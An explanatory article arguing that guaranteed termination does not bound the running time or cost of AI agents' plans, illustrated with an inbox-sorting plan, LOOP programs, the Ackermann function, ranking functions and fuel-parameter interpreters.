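# Why guaranteed termination does not bound running time or resource use

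## Halting, running time and cost: what a reviewer needs to know

A total language is a programming language in which every program eventually halts on every input. Python, JavaScript and most other widely used languages are not total, because they allow infinite loops. AI agents are programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions such as reading files, querying a database or sending messages. An agent can write its next steps as a program and submit it for approval. If the program is in a total language, the reviewer knows it will halt. But a program that is certain to halt can still run for longer than the age of the universe or spend any amount of money before it does.

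### Plans written as programs

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to check agents, defines a plan as a finite sequence of actions, each a call to one of the agent's tools. A tool is a function outside the model, such as a search, a payment or a file edit. A reviewer can therefore find the length of a plan and count the payments it makes.

Claude Code, the coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has a feature called dynamic workflows, in which the model writes a JavaScript script and a separate system runs it, starting more agents as the script directs. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* gives a small example in which one agent lists the source files in a directory, and the script then starts another agent for each file to look for missing authentication checks. The number of agents depends on the directory,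 so a reviewer can't tell it from the script, which is about a dozen lines long whether the directory holds three files or nine hundred.

The user usually gets a chance to refuse a run. Before starting, Claude Code displays the planned phases and offers to start, cancel or open the raw script. How often this prompt appears depends on the user's settings. In manual mode it appears before every run, unless the user has waived it for that workflow. In automatic mode it appears only at the first launch, and one mode skips it altogether. Approving too quickly can have serious consequences, since Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes runs that last hours or days. *Plan mode*, from the documentation of the coding tool Cursor, describes a looser arrangement in which a person reads and edits a written plan before the agent produces any code. A prose plan may be easier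 to follow, but it doesn't specify exactly what will run, so a reviewer has no definite basis for estimating the cost.

The reviewer can also be a program. In *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), an agent writes its plan in a small purpose-built language, and an automated prover examines the plan before the agent calls any tool. The prover checks that every call meets the tool's stated conditions, that the plan cannot get stuck halfway, and that every possible run obeys the business's rules. For instance, an airline's agent must look up whether a passenger has already flown before it cancels the booking. None of the three checks measures how many calls the plan makes or how much money it spends.

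The reviewer, whether a person or a program, reads the text and decides before it runs. Dantas and colleagues also allow for checks during and after a run, but an agent's actions can have effects that nobody can reverse, such as an unauthorised payment. A refusal before the run prevents such effects.

### The inbox plan and three questions about it

Suppose that an agent has the job of sorting a mailbox by subject and submits this plan:

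```
input: a list of N messages

for each message m:
    summary[m] = model("Summarise this message.", m)

for each pair of messages (a, b):
    same[a, b] = model("Do these concern the same matter?",
                       summary[a], summary[b])

return the messages, grouped by matter
```

There are N messages to summarise and N(N−1)/2 pairs to compare, so the plan makes N(N+1)/2 calls to the model.

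The run halts as long as every model call returns, because the list has a fixed length when the run begins and both loops go through it once.

A guarantee that the program halts does not limit how long it runs. Running time usually means the number of elementary steps a program takes, as a function of its input. Here it grows with the square of N, because comparisons soon outnumber all other steps. Elapsed time also depends on how fast the model replies and how many calls run at the same time.

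The resources a run uses grow at different rates. Memory grows only in proportion to N if the plan keeps nothing but the summaries and a group number for each message. Token use grows with the number of model calls, and cost grows with it, because providers bill by the token (a word or part of a word). The plan as written changes nothing outside itself. A version that archived duplicate messages would also act on the mailbox, at most once per message, and a reviewer might care more about those few actions than about everything else the run uses.

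### The halting problem and how total languages avoid it

It is easy to see that the inbox plan halts, but no procedure can decide whether every program halts. This question is called the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that it has no general solution. Suppose a checker could take any program and any input and always answer correctly, in finite time, whether the program halts on that input. Anyone could then write a second program, Contrary, that takes a program's text and uses the checker to find out whether that program halts when given its own text as input. Contrary loops forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. When Contrary is given its own text, it loops if the checker answers that it halts, and halts if the checker answers that it loops. The checker is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist. Running a program and waiting for it to halt doesn't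 solve the problem either. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, compares this to watching a kettle: once it boils, the matter is settled, but no amount of waiting proves that it never will.

The proof concerns a checker that must work for all programs, and many individual programs are easy to check. Pérez-Acle, who studies a gatekeeper that must approve or refuse an agent's programs, concludes from simulations on 2.2 million random programs that the difficulty is "adversarial rather than typical". It can also arise in programs that were not designed to cause it. One of the paper's examples is a plan that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and takes a forbidden action only if it finds one. Such a number exists only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, which mathematicians have not settled.

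Total languages avoid the halting problem by accepting only programs that halt. A program can run forever through a loop whose exit condition never becomes true or through a function that keeps calling itself, and a typical total language restricts both. The number of times a loop repeats must be fixed before it starts, and nothing inside the loop can change it. A function may call itself only on a smaller input, such as a list with one item fewer, so the calls eventually run out. These rules guarantee halting because a single instruction ends, and a fixed number of repetitions of something that ends also ends, however deeply the loops are nested.

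Banning recursion is not enough if a language still allows open-ended loops. *FAOPs* (Shanghooshabad, 2026) proposes a notation for company procedures that agents carry out, and forbids procedures from calling themselves, directly or through others. The notation still has loops that repeat until some condition holds, and the paper states that the ban "does not by itself bound execution"; a separate extension limits loops, external calls and waiting times. Such loops are natural in agent work. For example, one of the prompts that Anthropic suggests for workflows has agents repair type errors in a codebase until the check passes or two rounds in a row bring no progress. If each repair breaks something else, the number of rounds depends on what counts as progress. In a total language, the same plan would need a maximum, such as twenty rounds.

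Requiring programs to terminate restricts programmers very little. *Primitive Recursive Functions For A Working Programmer*, a 2024 essay, uses only fixed-count loops to build arithmetic, comparisons and pairs of numbers, and then to simulate any other program for a number of steps chosen in advance. It concludes that a program that ends after a billion years is no better in practice than one that never ends. A few nested fixed-count loops are enough to produce such a program.

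### What the inbox plan costs

The inbox plan is a less extreme example. If each call uses at most 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, at illustrative prices of $2 and $10 per million tokens respectively, it costs at most $0.004 + $0.005 = $0.009. Real model calls have no fixed price, so this ceiling is an assumption. The table gives the plan's totals for a small mailbox and a large one. The elapsed times assume that each call takes five seconds and that the calls run one after another.

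| | 50 messages | 5,000 messages |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 50 | 5,000 |
| Comparisons | 1,225 | 12,497,500 |
| Model calls in all | 1,275 | 12,502,500 |
| Tokens, at most | 3.2 million | 31.3 billion |
| Cost, at most | $11.48 | about $112,500 |
| Elapsed time | 1 hour 46 minutes | almost 2 years |

The plan is the same in both columns and both runs halt, but the large run, with a hundred times as many messages, costs nearly ten thousand times as much. Making sixteen calls at once, the default limit on simultaneous agents in Claude Code, would cut its running time from two years to about 45 days but would not change the bill. Nobody would have predicted the time or the bill by counting the computer's own steps, because apart from the model calls, the large run does only about 12.5 million rounds of bookkeeping, which a laptop can finish in seconds.

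To scale up the cost of a trial run correctly, a reviewer has to work out from the plan's structure how the cost grows. Anthropic advises users to gauge the spend on a large workflow by first running it on a small slice, such as one directory instead of the whole repository. This is sensible for a script that starts one agent per file, because the cost grows in proportion to the number of files. A reviewer who tried it on the inbox plan would pay up to $11.48 for 50 messages, multiply by 100, and expect a bill of about $1,150 for 5,000 messages, which would be too low by a factor of 98.

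### Five tests of a usable cost bound

A cost bound is a number or formula, known before a run, that the run's cost cannot exceed. Any program that halts on a given input has a finite cost on that input, so a bound always exists in principle. Whether it helps a reviewer make a yes-or-no decision depends on five things.

1. The reviewer knows it before approval. A formula qualifies only if the reviewer can fill in its variables. For the inbox plan, $0.009 × N(N+1)/2 becomes a sum of money as soon as someone counts the messages, whereas the script that starts one agent per file yields no comparable figure until the first agent has returned its list. Finding out by running the plan is no answer, and in the worst case nothing quicker is available. Pérez-Acle proves that if the rules apply only to a plan's first T steps, a checker can always reach a verdict, but that any checker which is never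 wrong must spend roughly T steps on some plans.

2. It is in units the reviewer cares about. Somebody with a spending limit needs dollars; somebody answerable for a customer database needs the number of records that the plan may change. A count of processor instructions serves neither of them, unless there is a reliable way to convert it.

3. It is sound, meaning that no run exceeds it. Small slips in the counting destroy soundness. Liu (2026), in *$\lambda_A$*, a paper on a formal language for agents, gives a proof that an agent with a cap of n rounds on its loop costs at most n times the price of its dearest call, and works out $0.20 for twenty rounds at $0.01. The proof counts one priced call per round. Yet Liu's own breakdown of a round has a model call followed by a tool call, and the definition of cost covers both. With a tool that also charges $0.01, the twenty rounds could cost $0.40.

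4. It is tight enough to inform the decision, meaning that real runs come reasonably close to it. Suppose that a typical call in the inbox plan uses 400 tokens of input and 20 of output, which comes to $0.001. The large run then costs about $12,500 against a bound of $112,500. The bound is sound, and a reviewer with $50,000 to spend would still turn down a plan that was affordable. For the 50-message run the same ninefold gap, $1.28 against $11.48, would probably change nobody's mind.

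5. It is clear what state is left if the run hits a limit. Some bounds hold only because something cuts the run off. Imagine that the 5,000-message run stops at $100. At the ceiling price this pays for 11,111 calls, which cover all 5,000 summaries and 6,111 comparisons. If the plan takes the pairs in order, it has by then compared the first message with all the others and the second with 1,112 of them, which is about one comparison in two thousand, and no grouping of the mailbox can come out of it. Effects outside the program are more awkward still, because stopping a run does not reverse them. In Claude Code, when an agent stalls and the system restarts it, the files that it had already changed stay changed and the tokens that it had used still count towards the total. A version of the inbox plan that archived duplicates as it went would leave a mailbox with some of them gone, and the owner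 would need a record of which.

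## How programs with only bounded loops can run astronomically long

The work in the inbox plan grows with the square of the number of messages. The running time of other programs built only from bounded loops grows far faster, and some of these programs are only five lines long. In *The complexity of loop programs* (1967), Meyer and Ritchie asked whether anyone can look at a program and determine an upper bound on its running time. No procedure can do this for all programs, because it would also solve the halting problem. They therefore studied a smaller language, in which every program halts, and worked out what a reader can learn about a program's running time from its text alone.

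### LOOP programs

A LOOP program works on registers, which are named stores that each hold a whole number, zero or larger, of any size. Three of the language's five instructions change a register: `X = 0`, `X = Y` (copy the number in Y to X) and `X = X + 1`. The other two, `LOOP X` and `END`, enclose a block of instructions, which the computer repeats as many times as the number in X. This program doubles X:

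```
LOOP X
    X = X + 1
END
```

If X is 5 when the loop begins, the block runs five times and X ends at 10. The starting value fixes the number of passes, so raising X inside the loop doesn't prolong it. Most programming languages lack this rule. *A Programming Language Oriented Approach to Computability* (2014) points out that in C, a `for` loop meant to count up to ten may never stop if its body keeps lowering the counter. A Python `for` loop that adds an item to its own list on every pass never reaches the end of the list. A reviewer who sees `for` in a plan can't conclude that the loop is bounded without knowing how the language handles changes to the counter or list inside the loop.

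The language has no subtraction and no "if", but short programs can do the work of both. To lower X by one, a program sets A to 0 and then runs a loop on X whose block copies A to X and adds one to A. After each pass X is one less than A, and A ends at X's old value, so X ends one below it. A loop on a register that holds 0 or 1 works as an "if", since its block runs once or not at all. Meyer and Ritchie list addition, multiplication, exponentiation and finding the x-th prime among the functions that LOOP programs can compute, and remark that finding one they can't compute takes some care.

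They also prove that LOOP programs compute exactly the primitive recursive functions, which logicians had defined earlier without reference to computers. The definition starts from a few trivial functions, such as adding one, and allows two ways of making new ones. The results of some functions may be used as inputs to another, and a function's value at y + 1 may be computed from its value at y. The factorial is an example of the second way, since 0! is 1 and (y + 1)! is (y + 1) times y!. A loop that runs y times, updating one register each time, computes any function defined in the second way. Conversely, each loop in a LOOP program amounts to one such definition.

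Almost every useful algorithm can be written in a language with only bounded loops. *Primitive Recursive Functions For A Working Programmer* uses fixed-count loops to build a simulation that can reproduce any program that finishes within 2^(2^N) steps on an input of size N, though the simulation runs no faster than the original program.

### Doubling inside a loop

Putting the doubling program inside a second loop is enough to outlast the universe. Suppose that X starts at 1:

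```
LOOP N
    LOOP X
        X = X + 1
    END
END
```

Each round of the outer loop doubles X. With N = 3, X goes from 1 to 2, then 4, then 8, which takes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 increments. In general, X ends at 2^N after 2^N − 1 increments. The table gives the running time on a machine that does a billion increments a second.

| N | Increments | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,023 | a microsecond |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 1 second |
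| 50 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 13 days |
| 70 | 1.2 × 10^21 | 37,000 years |
| 89 | 6.2 × 10^26 | 20 billion years |

The universe is about 13.8 billion years old, so a run with N = 89 that had begun at the Big Bang would still have some six billion years to go. The run takes this long because the inner loop repeats X times, and the program itself keeps enlarging X. If both loops ran N times, the program would do only 89 × 89 = 7,921 increments and finish at once. *Operational methods in semantics* (2025) states more generally that repeating a fast operation once for each symbol of the input can produce data of exponential size, even though each operation takes only polynomial time (at most a constant times a fixed power of the length of its own input). This can happen because each operation receives the enlarged output of the one before.

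The same thing can happen in a plan that looks sensible. Suppose that an agent has to answer an email and has N sentences that the reply could include or leave out. It proposes to try every combination:

```
input: a list of N optional sentences

drafts = [an empty reply]
for each sentence s:
    drafts = drafts + [d with s added, for each d in drafts]

for each draft d:
    score[d] = model("How good is this reply?", d)

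return the draft with the highest score
```

Both loops are bounded. The first goes through the sentences once, and the second goes once through a list that no longer changes. But each sentence doubles the list of drafts, because the first loop copies every existing draft and adds the sentence to the copy, so the plan makes 2^N model calls for N sentences. If each sentence is about 20 tokens long, a draft of up to 89 sentences stays under 2,000 input tokens, and the ceiling of $0.009 per call from the inbox plan applies. The plan costs at most $9.22 for ten sentences, $9,437 for twenty and $9.7 million for thirty. A reviewer who tried it on ten sentences and doubled the bill to allow for twenty would underestimate the cost by a factor of 512.

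In practice a computer might run out of memory before it spent the $9.7 million, because the plan builds the whole list of drafts before it makes its first call. A million drafts take up less than a gigabyte, but the billion drafts for thirty sentences take up more than a terabyte. A version that composed the drafts one at a time would need hardly any memory and would keep calling the model until somebody stopped it or the money ran out.

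### A bound from the shape of the program

To measure how fast the values computed by nested loops can grow, Meyer and Ritchie define a series of functions, each of which repeats the one before. The function f0 adds 2 to its input, except that it adds only 1 to the inputs 0 and 1. Starting from 1 and applying f0 x times gives f1(x), doing the same with f1 gives f2(x), and so on. For x above zero, f1(x) = 2x, f2(x) = 2^x, and f3(x) is a tower of x twos, each the exponent of the one below it.

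| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f0(x) | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| f1(x) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| f2(x) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| f3(x) | 2 | 4 | 16 | 65,536 | 2^65,536 |

The last number in the table has 19,729 digits. The next value, f3(6), has more digits than the observable universe has atoms.

Each of these functions corresponds to a depth of loop nesting. One loop can double a number, which computes f1, and putting that loop inside another computes f2. A third loop around that program computes f3. On each round it copies X into the counter that sets how many times X is doubled, then resets X to 1, so X goes through 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536. By Meyer and Ritchie's Bounding Theorem, the running time of a program with k instructions and loops nested at most n deep never exceeds the result of applying f_n k times in a row, starting from the largest input. The bound depends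 on k because a longer program can run several blocks in sequence. For example, three copies of the f2 program, each using the previous result as its N, reach 2^(2^(2^N)).

The theorem gives a bound for every LOOP program without running it, so it can be tried on the inbox plan. This LOOP program counts the plan's model calls in a register C, with C and M starting at zero:

```
LOOP N
    M = M + 1
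    LOOP M
        C = C + 1
    END
END
```

On each round, the plan takes the next message, the m-th, and makes one call to summarise it and m − 1 calls to compare it with the earlier messages, for a total of m calls. The order differs from the original plan, but the total over all rounds is the same. For 50 messages, C ends at 1,275 after 1,325 instructions by Meyer and Ritchie's count, which ignores the LOOP and END lines. The program has six instructions and a depth of two, so the bound is f2 applied six times to 50. The first application gives 2^50, about a million billion. The second gives a number with some 340 trillion digits, and the bound requires four more applications after that.

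This bound is sound, and a reviewer can compute it before approving anything, but it would lead them to reject a plan that costs $11.48. It uses only the program's depth and length, so it must also cover the worst program of the same shape. The doubling program has the same depth and one fewer instruction, but it takes 2^N steps, while the plan takes a number of steps proportional to N².

Every LOOP program also has an exact bound on its running time, which a LOOP program of the same depth can compute. Adding `T = T + 1` after each instruction that changes a register, where T is a register the original program doesn't use, produces a program that counts the original's steps. Meyer and Ritchie point out that this bound is useless, since it amounts to predicting that the program "will run as long as it runs". Computing it requires doing all the work of the original program as well as the counting.

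A reviewer would like a procedure that reads a program and detects when it runs much faster than its loops suggest. Some cases are easy. If a program sets T to 0 and then puts an enormous block inside `LOOP T`, it skips the block, however deep the block's loops are. Meyer and Ritchie also prove that whenever a program finishes within a bound for depth n, where n is at least 2, some LOOP program with loops only n deep computes the same function. But no procedure can always tell whether a program is much faster than its loops suggest. For programs of depth n, where n is at least 3, they prove that it is undecidable whether the running time stays within the kind of bound that belongs to depth n−1, meaning f_(n−1) applied some fixed number of times.

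The halting problem also limits how tightly we can bound the running time of LOOP programs. For any program Q in an ordinary language, we can write a LOOP program that, given x, simulates Q for x steps, sets a register Z to x if Q has halted by then and to 0 if not, and then computes f3(Z). The simulation needs loops two deep and f3 needs three. If Q never halts, Z is always 0 and the program stays within a bound of the f2 kind. If Q halts after 1,000 steps, the program computes f3(x) for every x from 1,000 upwards, and f3 eventually exceeds any fixed number of applications of f2. A procedure that could distinguish these cases would decide whether Q halts, so none exists. Any method for bounding LOOP programs therefore leaves infinitely many programs for which it can do no better than the Bounding Theorem. Polynomial growth becomes decidable only in weaker loop languages, such as those that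 *Tight Polynomial Worst-Case Bounds for Loop Programs* (2019) discusses.

### The Ackermann function

Some total languages also let a function call itself on ever smaller inputs, and this makes it possible to compute functions that no LOOP program can. The standard example takes its name from the German mathematician Wilhelm Ackermann, who published the original version in 1928. In its usual modern form it has two inputs and three rules:

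```
A(0, n) = n + 1
A(m, 0) = A(m − 1, 1)                 for m above 0
A(m, n) = A(m − 1, A(m, n − 1))       for m and n above 0
```

Raising m by one is much like adding a nested loop. A(1, n) is n + 2, A(2, n) is 2n + 3, and A(3, n) is 2^(n+3) − 3. A(4, n) is a tower of n + 3 twos, minus 3, so A(4, 1) is 65,533 and A(4, 2) is 2^65,536 − 3. Every LOOP program has a fixed nesting depth, and for each depth, A(m, n) with a large enough m grows faster than any function that programs of that depth can compute. A(x, x) raises both inputs together, so it outgrows every function that a LOOP program can compute.

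Proving that the Ackermann function halts is still easy. In Xi's *Dependent Types for Program Termination Verification*, the programmer writes the pair ⟨m, n⟩ next to the function's definition, and a type checker, which normally checks what kind of data each expression produces, verifies that the pair gets smaller with every recursive call. Pairs are ordered like words in a dictionary, by the first number and then, if the first numbers are equal, by the second. The function calls itself on ⟨m − 1, 1⟩, ⟨m, n − 1⟩ and ⟨m − 1, k⟩, where k is the result of the inner call. All three pairs are smaller than ⟨m, n⟩, however large k is. A descending sequence of such pairs has to end, because the second number can fall only finitely often before the first has to fall, and the first can't fall below zero.

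Checking these three comparisons is trivial, but running the function takes astronomically long even for A(4, 2), because the only rule that makes a number larger adds one to it. The result has 19,729 digits, so the program has to add one roughly 2^65,536 times.

### What a halting proof implies about running time

Xi's pair is a ranking function, a quantity attached to each state of a program that decreases with every step and can't decrease forever. *Termination Analysis of Linear-Constraint Programs* (2025) traces the method back to Turing in 1948 and credits Robert Floyd with popularising it in 1967. When the quantity is a single whole number, the proof of halting also bounds the running time, since a number that starts at 500 can fall at most 500 times. For the inbox plan, the number of model calls left is such a quantity. With 5,000 messages, it starts at 12,502,500 and falls by one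 with each call.

In principle every deterministic program that halts has a ranking function of this simple kind, namely the number of steps left. But finding it may be as hard as running the program, so people who prove termination often use pairs or longer lists of numbers, each of which is easy to read off the program. Schmitz (2014), in *Complexity Bounds for Ordinal-Based Termination*, examines how much a proof of this kind establishes beyond the fact that the program halts. One of his examples is a single loop with three variables:

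```
while x >= 0 and y > 0:
    if x > 0:
        x = x - 1
        n = 2 * n
    else:
        x = n
        y = y - 1
        n = 2 * n
```

On every round, either x drops by one and y stays the same, or y drops and x may jump to any value. The pair ⟨y, x⟩ therefore decreases in lexicographic order, so the loop halts. But n doubles on every round, even while x counts down, and whenever x reaches zero the loop resets it to the current value of n. The table shows the number of rounds when x and n both start at 1.

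| y at the start | Rounds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 22 |
| 4 | 2,097,175 |
| 5 | a number with more than 600,000 digits |

Schmitz notes that the running time exceeds a tower of exponentials whose height depends on y. Someone testing this loop with y = 1, 2 and 3 would see nothing unusual and have no reason to expect that, in practice, y = 5 would never finish.

A decreasing pair does not by itself bound the number of steps. The pair after ⟨1, 0⟩ might be ⟨0, 10⟩ or ⟨0, 10 trillion⟩, since both are smaller. A bound also requires a limit on how much the numbers can grow in a single step, which Schmitz calls the control. In the loop above, no number more than doubles in a step. Given the control, Schmitz derives an exact formula for the length of the longest possible descent, and a corollary in *Complexity Bounds for Ordinal-Based Termination* uses the formula to bound running time.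 These bounds fall into a hierarchy of complexity classes. If the ranking function is a list of d numbers and growth per step is at most proportional, the bound lies on level d + 1. Pairs are therefore on level 3, the class of problems solvable in time up to a tower of exponentials whose height grows with the input. Each number added to the list raises the bound by one level, and the Ackermann function is above all the finite levels.

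Schmitz concedes that these bounds are far too high for practitioners, who mostly want polynomial ones. But the loop above runs for about as long as its bound allows, so no theorem could give a smaller bound for all programs with a proof of that form.

A stricter control gives a much tighter bound. In the inbox plan's comparison loops, the first number can count the messages that have yet to take their turn as message a, and the second can count the partners remaining for the current one. This pair falls with every comparison, and neither number ever exceeds N. No pair can repeat in a descending sequence, so there are at most (N + 1)² comparisons, or about 25 million for 5,000 messages. At $0.009 each, they would cost $225,000, which is twice the true ceiling but still a figure a reviewer could use. Deriving this bound requires knowing that nothing in the loops increases N, which the halting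 proof doesn't require.

No such help is available for the Ackermann function. Its pair decreases with every call, but the number k in ⟨m − 1, k⟩ is a value of the Ackermann function, so the second number can grow enormously from one call to the next. Language models can now propose ranking functions, as *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (2026) describes, and an agent might well attach one to its plan. If that function is a pair or a longer list, the reviewer would still need to check how fast its numbers can grow.

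### The limit that memory sets

Registers in a LOOP program can hold numbers of any size, but a real computer has a fixed amount of memory, which limits how long a halting program can run in any language. A machine with b bits of memory has at most 2^b different states, so if it is still running after 2^b steps, it must have repeated a state. A deterministic machine always does the same thing from the same state, so it will repeat the same cycle forever. Such a machine therefore either halts within 2^b steps or never halts, and running it for that long would in principle settle the halting problem for it.

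The wait required is impractical. A machine with 89 bits of memory, about eleven bytes, can take up to 2^89 steps before it repeats a state, which is 20 billion years at a billion steps a second. Even a cheap phone has billions of bytes. The argument also assumes that the machine receives no outside input, but a plan that calls a model receives new data with each reply. It can return to an earlier state and then continue differently because the next reply is different, so the bound covers at most the stretches between calls.

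### Is a halting guarantee worth anything?

Meyer and Ritchie did not expect anyone to use their bounds. If nothing smaller than f7 bounds a program's running time, they wrote, it "might just as well contain an infinite loop", because it would not finish within the lifetime of the Milky Way on any input larger than two. Two is an exception because all their functions are defined so that they give 4 for the input 2. For the input 3, f5 gives a tower of 65,536 twos. They add that one could object in the same way to far smaller bounds such as x^7. At a billion steps a second, a program that takes x^7 steps needs about 32,000 years for x = 1,000.

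*Primitive Recursive Functions For A Working Programmer* applies this to language design. Any mechanism that stops slow programs, such as a counter that aborts the run after a billion steps, also stops endless ones, and it works in any language. On this view, banning unbounded loops adds nothing. The essay says a ban might encourage people to write simpler programs, but its author is unsure even of that.

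This argument is right about time and money, as the drafts plan illustrates. It is certain to halt, but with thirty sentences it can cost $9.7 million. That doesn't show that the guarantee is worthless, though. In a language with only bounded loops, a computable bound always exists, as *Flowchart Programs, Regular Expressions, and Decidability of Polynomial Growth-Rate* (2014) stresses, while in Python no procedure can supply one for every program that halts. The bound that works for all LOOP programs is far too loose to be useful, but a person can often find a much tighter one for a particular plan, and bounded loops make that easier. The formula N(N+1)/2 for the inbox plan comes straight from its loops, since the number of rounds in each is known before it starts. If the plan instead compared messages until the grouping looked right, there would be no number of rounds to put into a formula.

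The guarantee also rules out a common kind of mistake. Xi wants termination checks mainly because they reveal errors, and does not propose that programmers write only programs that are certain to halt. If a programmer knows that a function ought to halt and the check fails, something may be wrong with the function. For example, a plan might keep retrying an attachment that will never open. With a $100 cap, it would spend the whole $100 and return nothing. A language that required a maximum number of retries would rule out the endless retries before the run, for a mailbox of any size. An endless retry loop never finishes, even with one message, whereas a slow program with bounded loops is often harmless on small inputs. The doubling program takes a microsecond for N = 10, though a program with the number 89 in its own text can be slow even on small inputs.

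The termination guarantee matters most in proof assistants, programs such as Lean and Rocq that check mathematical proofs. In these systems a statement corresponds to a type, and a proof of the statement is a program of that type. A proof that A implies B is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. If such a system didn't require termination, it could accept a function f that is declared to take a proof of 1 = 1 and return a proof of 1 = 2, with the definition f(p) = f(p). The types match because both sides have the type 1 = 2. The function never returns anything, but f applied to a proof of 1 = 1 would count as a proof that 1 = 2, and from that one can prove any statement.

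A function that would take 20 billion years to produce its proof is still a valid proof, because the checker examines its text and usually doesn't need to run it to the end. For an agent's plan, this matters only if the plan comes with a machine-checked proof, for example that it never makes more than N(N+1)/2 model calls. The reviewer's trust in that number then depends on the checker's ban on functions like f.

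## Fuel parameters: a counter written into the program

The ban on functions that might never return is awkward for people who use proof assistants to study ordinary programming languages. They usually begin by writing an interpreter, a function that takes a program and the starting values of its variables and returns the final values. The interpreter runs forever if the program does, so the proof assistant rejects it. The usual remedy is to give the interpreter an extra argument, a whole number called fuel. Each time the interpreter calls itself, it passes on a smaller number, and at zero it stops, even if the program hasn't finished. An agent's plan can carry the same kind of counter, but whether it limits the plan's running time or resource use depends on what it counts.

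### An interpreter that always halts

This interpreter handles a small language with assignments, sequences and `while` loops:

```
run(program, state, fuel):
    if fuel = 0: return OUT_OF_FUEL
    if program is "x = e":
        return state with x set to the value of e
    if program is "first; second":
        middle = run(first, state, fuel − 1)
        if middle = OUT_OF_FUEL: return OUT_OF_FUEL
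        return run(second, middle, fuel − 1)
    if program is "while test: body":
        if test is false in state: return state
        middle = run(body, state, fuel − 1)
        if middle = OUT_OF_FUEL: return OUT_OF_FUEL
        return run(program, middle, fuel − 1)
```

The last line runs the interpreter on the same loop again, which could go on forever without fuel. Rocq (called Coq until 2025) accepts a recursive function only if it can find an argument that shrinks with every call, and the counter provides one, as *A Comparison of Big-step Semantics Definition Styles* (2020) explains.

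The loop `while X > 0: X = X − 1` needs three units of fuel when X starts at 2. The interpreter runs the first round and calls itself on the loop with X = 1 and two units left, then runs the second round and calls itself with X = 0 and one unit left. The test is now false, so it returns X = 0. If it starts with only two units, the body of the second round gets none, and the result is `OUT_OF_FUEL`. In general, this loop needs one unit more than the starting value of X.

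If `run` returns a final state with n units of fuel, it returns the same state with any larger number, because the interpreter uses the number only to check whether it has reached zero. In *ImpCEvalFun*, a chapter of the online Rocq textbook Software Foundations, readers build an interpreter of this kind. The exercises use this property, stated as the theorem `ceval_step_more`, to help prove that the interpreter agrees with a definition of the language that has no fuel. The theorem helps because the two halves of a sequence may need different amounts of fuel. If one half finishes with 10 units and the other with 400, both finish with 400.

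### What running out of fuel proves

With 1,000 units of fuel and X starting at 1,000, the countdown loop returns `OUT_OF_FUEL`, though one more unit would have been enough. The endless loop `while true: X = X` also returns `OUT_OF_FUEL` with 1,000 units, and would do so with any number. You can't tell from the result alone which program produced it.

*Functional Big-step Semantics* (Owens, Myreen and colleagues, 2016) defines a program as terminating if some amount of fuel lets it finish, and as running forever if it times out with every amount. No number of failed runs can show that every amount fails, but a person may be able to prove it for a particular program. For example, if the endless loop times out with n units, it also times out with n + 1, because it calls itself with n.

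Proofs that cover every amount of fuel are common in work on programming languages. *Big-Stop Semantics* (2025) gives a typical example, a theorem that a program which passes the type checker produces either a value of the right type or the out-of-fuel error, whatever amount of fuel it is given. The theorem also covers programs that never end, because it holds for every amount of fuel and so for every finite part of the run, however long. The same method could prove that a plan never emails anyone outside the company, however long it runs. Such a proof does not bound running time or resource use, because it holds equally for ten units of fuel and for ten trillion.

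The out-of-fuel result must also look different from an ordinary one. The early version of the interpreter in Software Foundations always returns a plain state, so nobody can tell from the result whether the program finished or ran out of fuel. The next version returns either a state or a marker that means "none". Without such a marker, the inbox plan could return a half-finished grouping as if it were complete.

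### Which steps the clock counts

A semantics precisely defines what the programs in a language do, and a big-step semantics relates a whole program directly to its result. Owens and colleagues recommend writing a big-step semantics as an interpreter with fuel, which they call a clock. Their main example is FOR, a small language with C-like `for` loops and a `break` statement.

The clock for FOR goes down only when a loop repeats. When the interpreter calls itself on one half of a sequence or one branch of an "if", it works on a smaller piece of text, which can't continue forever. The proof that the interpreter halts uses a decreasing pair, as Xi does for the Ackermann function. The pair consists of the clock and the size of the current statement.

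Even so, this clock limits all the work a FOR program does. Between two ticks, the interpreter can run each operation in the text at most once. If the text contains 40 operations and the clock starts at 1,000, the program does at most 40 × 1,001 = 40,040 operations. If one of the 40 is a model call, the program makes at most 1,001 calls.

Counting every step, rather than only loops, makes it harder to prove that two programs are equal. *Clocked Definitions in HOL* (Kumar and Myreen, 2018) demonstrates this with a program that runs p and then q. Adding one instruction that does nothing after p and another before q leaves the program's behaviour unchanged. But if every recursive call uses fuel, the padded version needs more of it, and a proof that the two are equal has to include conditions on the clock. If only loops use fuel, the two versions agree for every starting amount. When every step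 uses fuel, a plan that a reviewer approved with exactly enough might also no longer finish after an edit that only tidied the text.

### Depth or total

In the interpreter `run`, both halves of a sequence receive `fuel − 1`, however much the first half uses. Fuel therefore limits how deeply calls can nest, but the total number of calls can be much larger. Software Foundations warns readers not to mistake fuel for a count of steps.

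Kumar and Myreen compare this with a clock that each call returns along with its result. The next call then starts with whatever is left:

```
(middle, left) = run(first, state, fuel)
return run(second, middle, left)
```

This makes the fuel a shared total. Owens and colleagues also use a shared total, since they store the clock with the program's variables.

The difference matters a great deal for the inbox plan. Suppose the plan compares messages with two nested loops, the outer over all messages and the inner over the messages later in the list. Each round of either loop uses one unit of fuel, nothing else uses any, and the plan starts with 5,000 units for 5,000 messages.

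If the number limits depth, the summary loop gets 5,000 units, which is exactly enough, and the comparison loop then starts with its own 5,000. The inner loop gets 4,999 units for 4,999 later messages in the first round, 4,998 units for 4,998 messages in the second, and so on. The plan finishes after 12,502,500 model calls, which cost up to about $112,500. If the number is a shared total, the summaries use all of it, and the plan stops before the first comparison, having spent at most $45.

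A function that calls itself more than once can use far more. This one breaks a question into smaller questions:

```
research(question, fuel):
    if fuel = 0: return "no answer"
    (a, b) = model("Split this question into two.", question)
    return research(a, fuel − 1) + research(b, fuel − 1)
```

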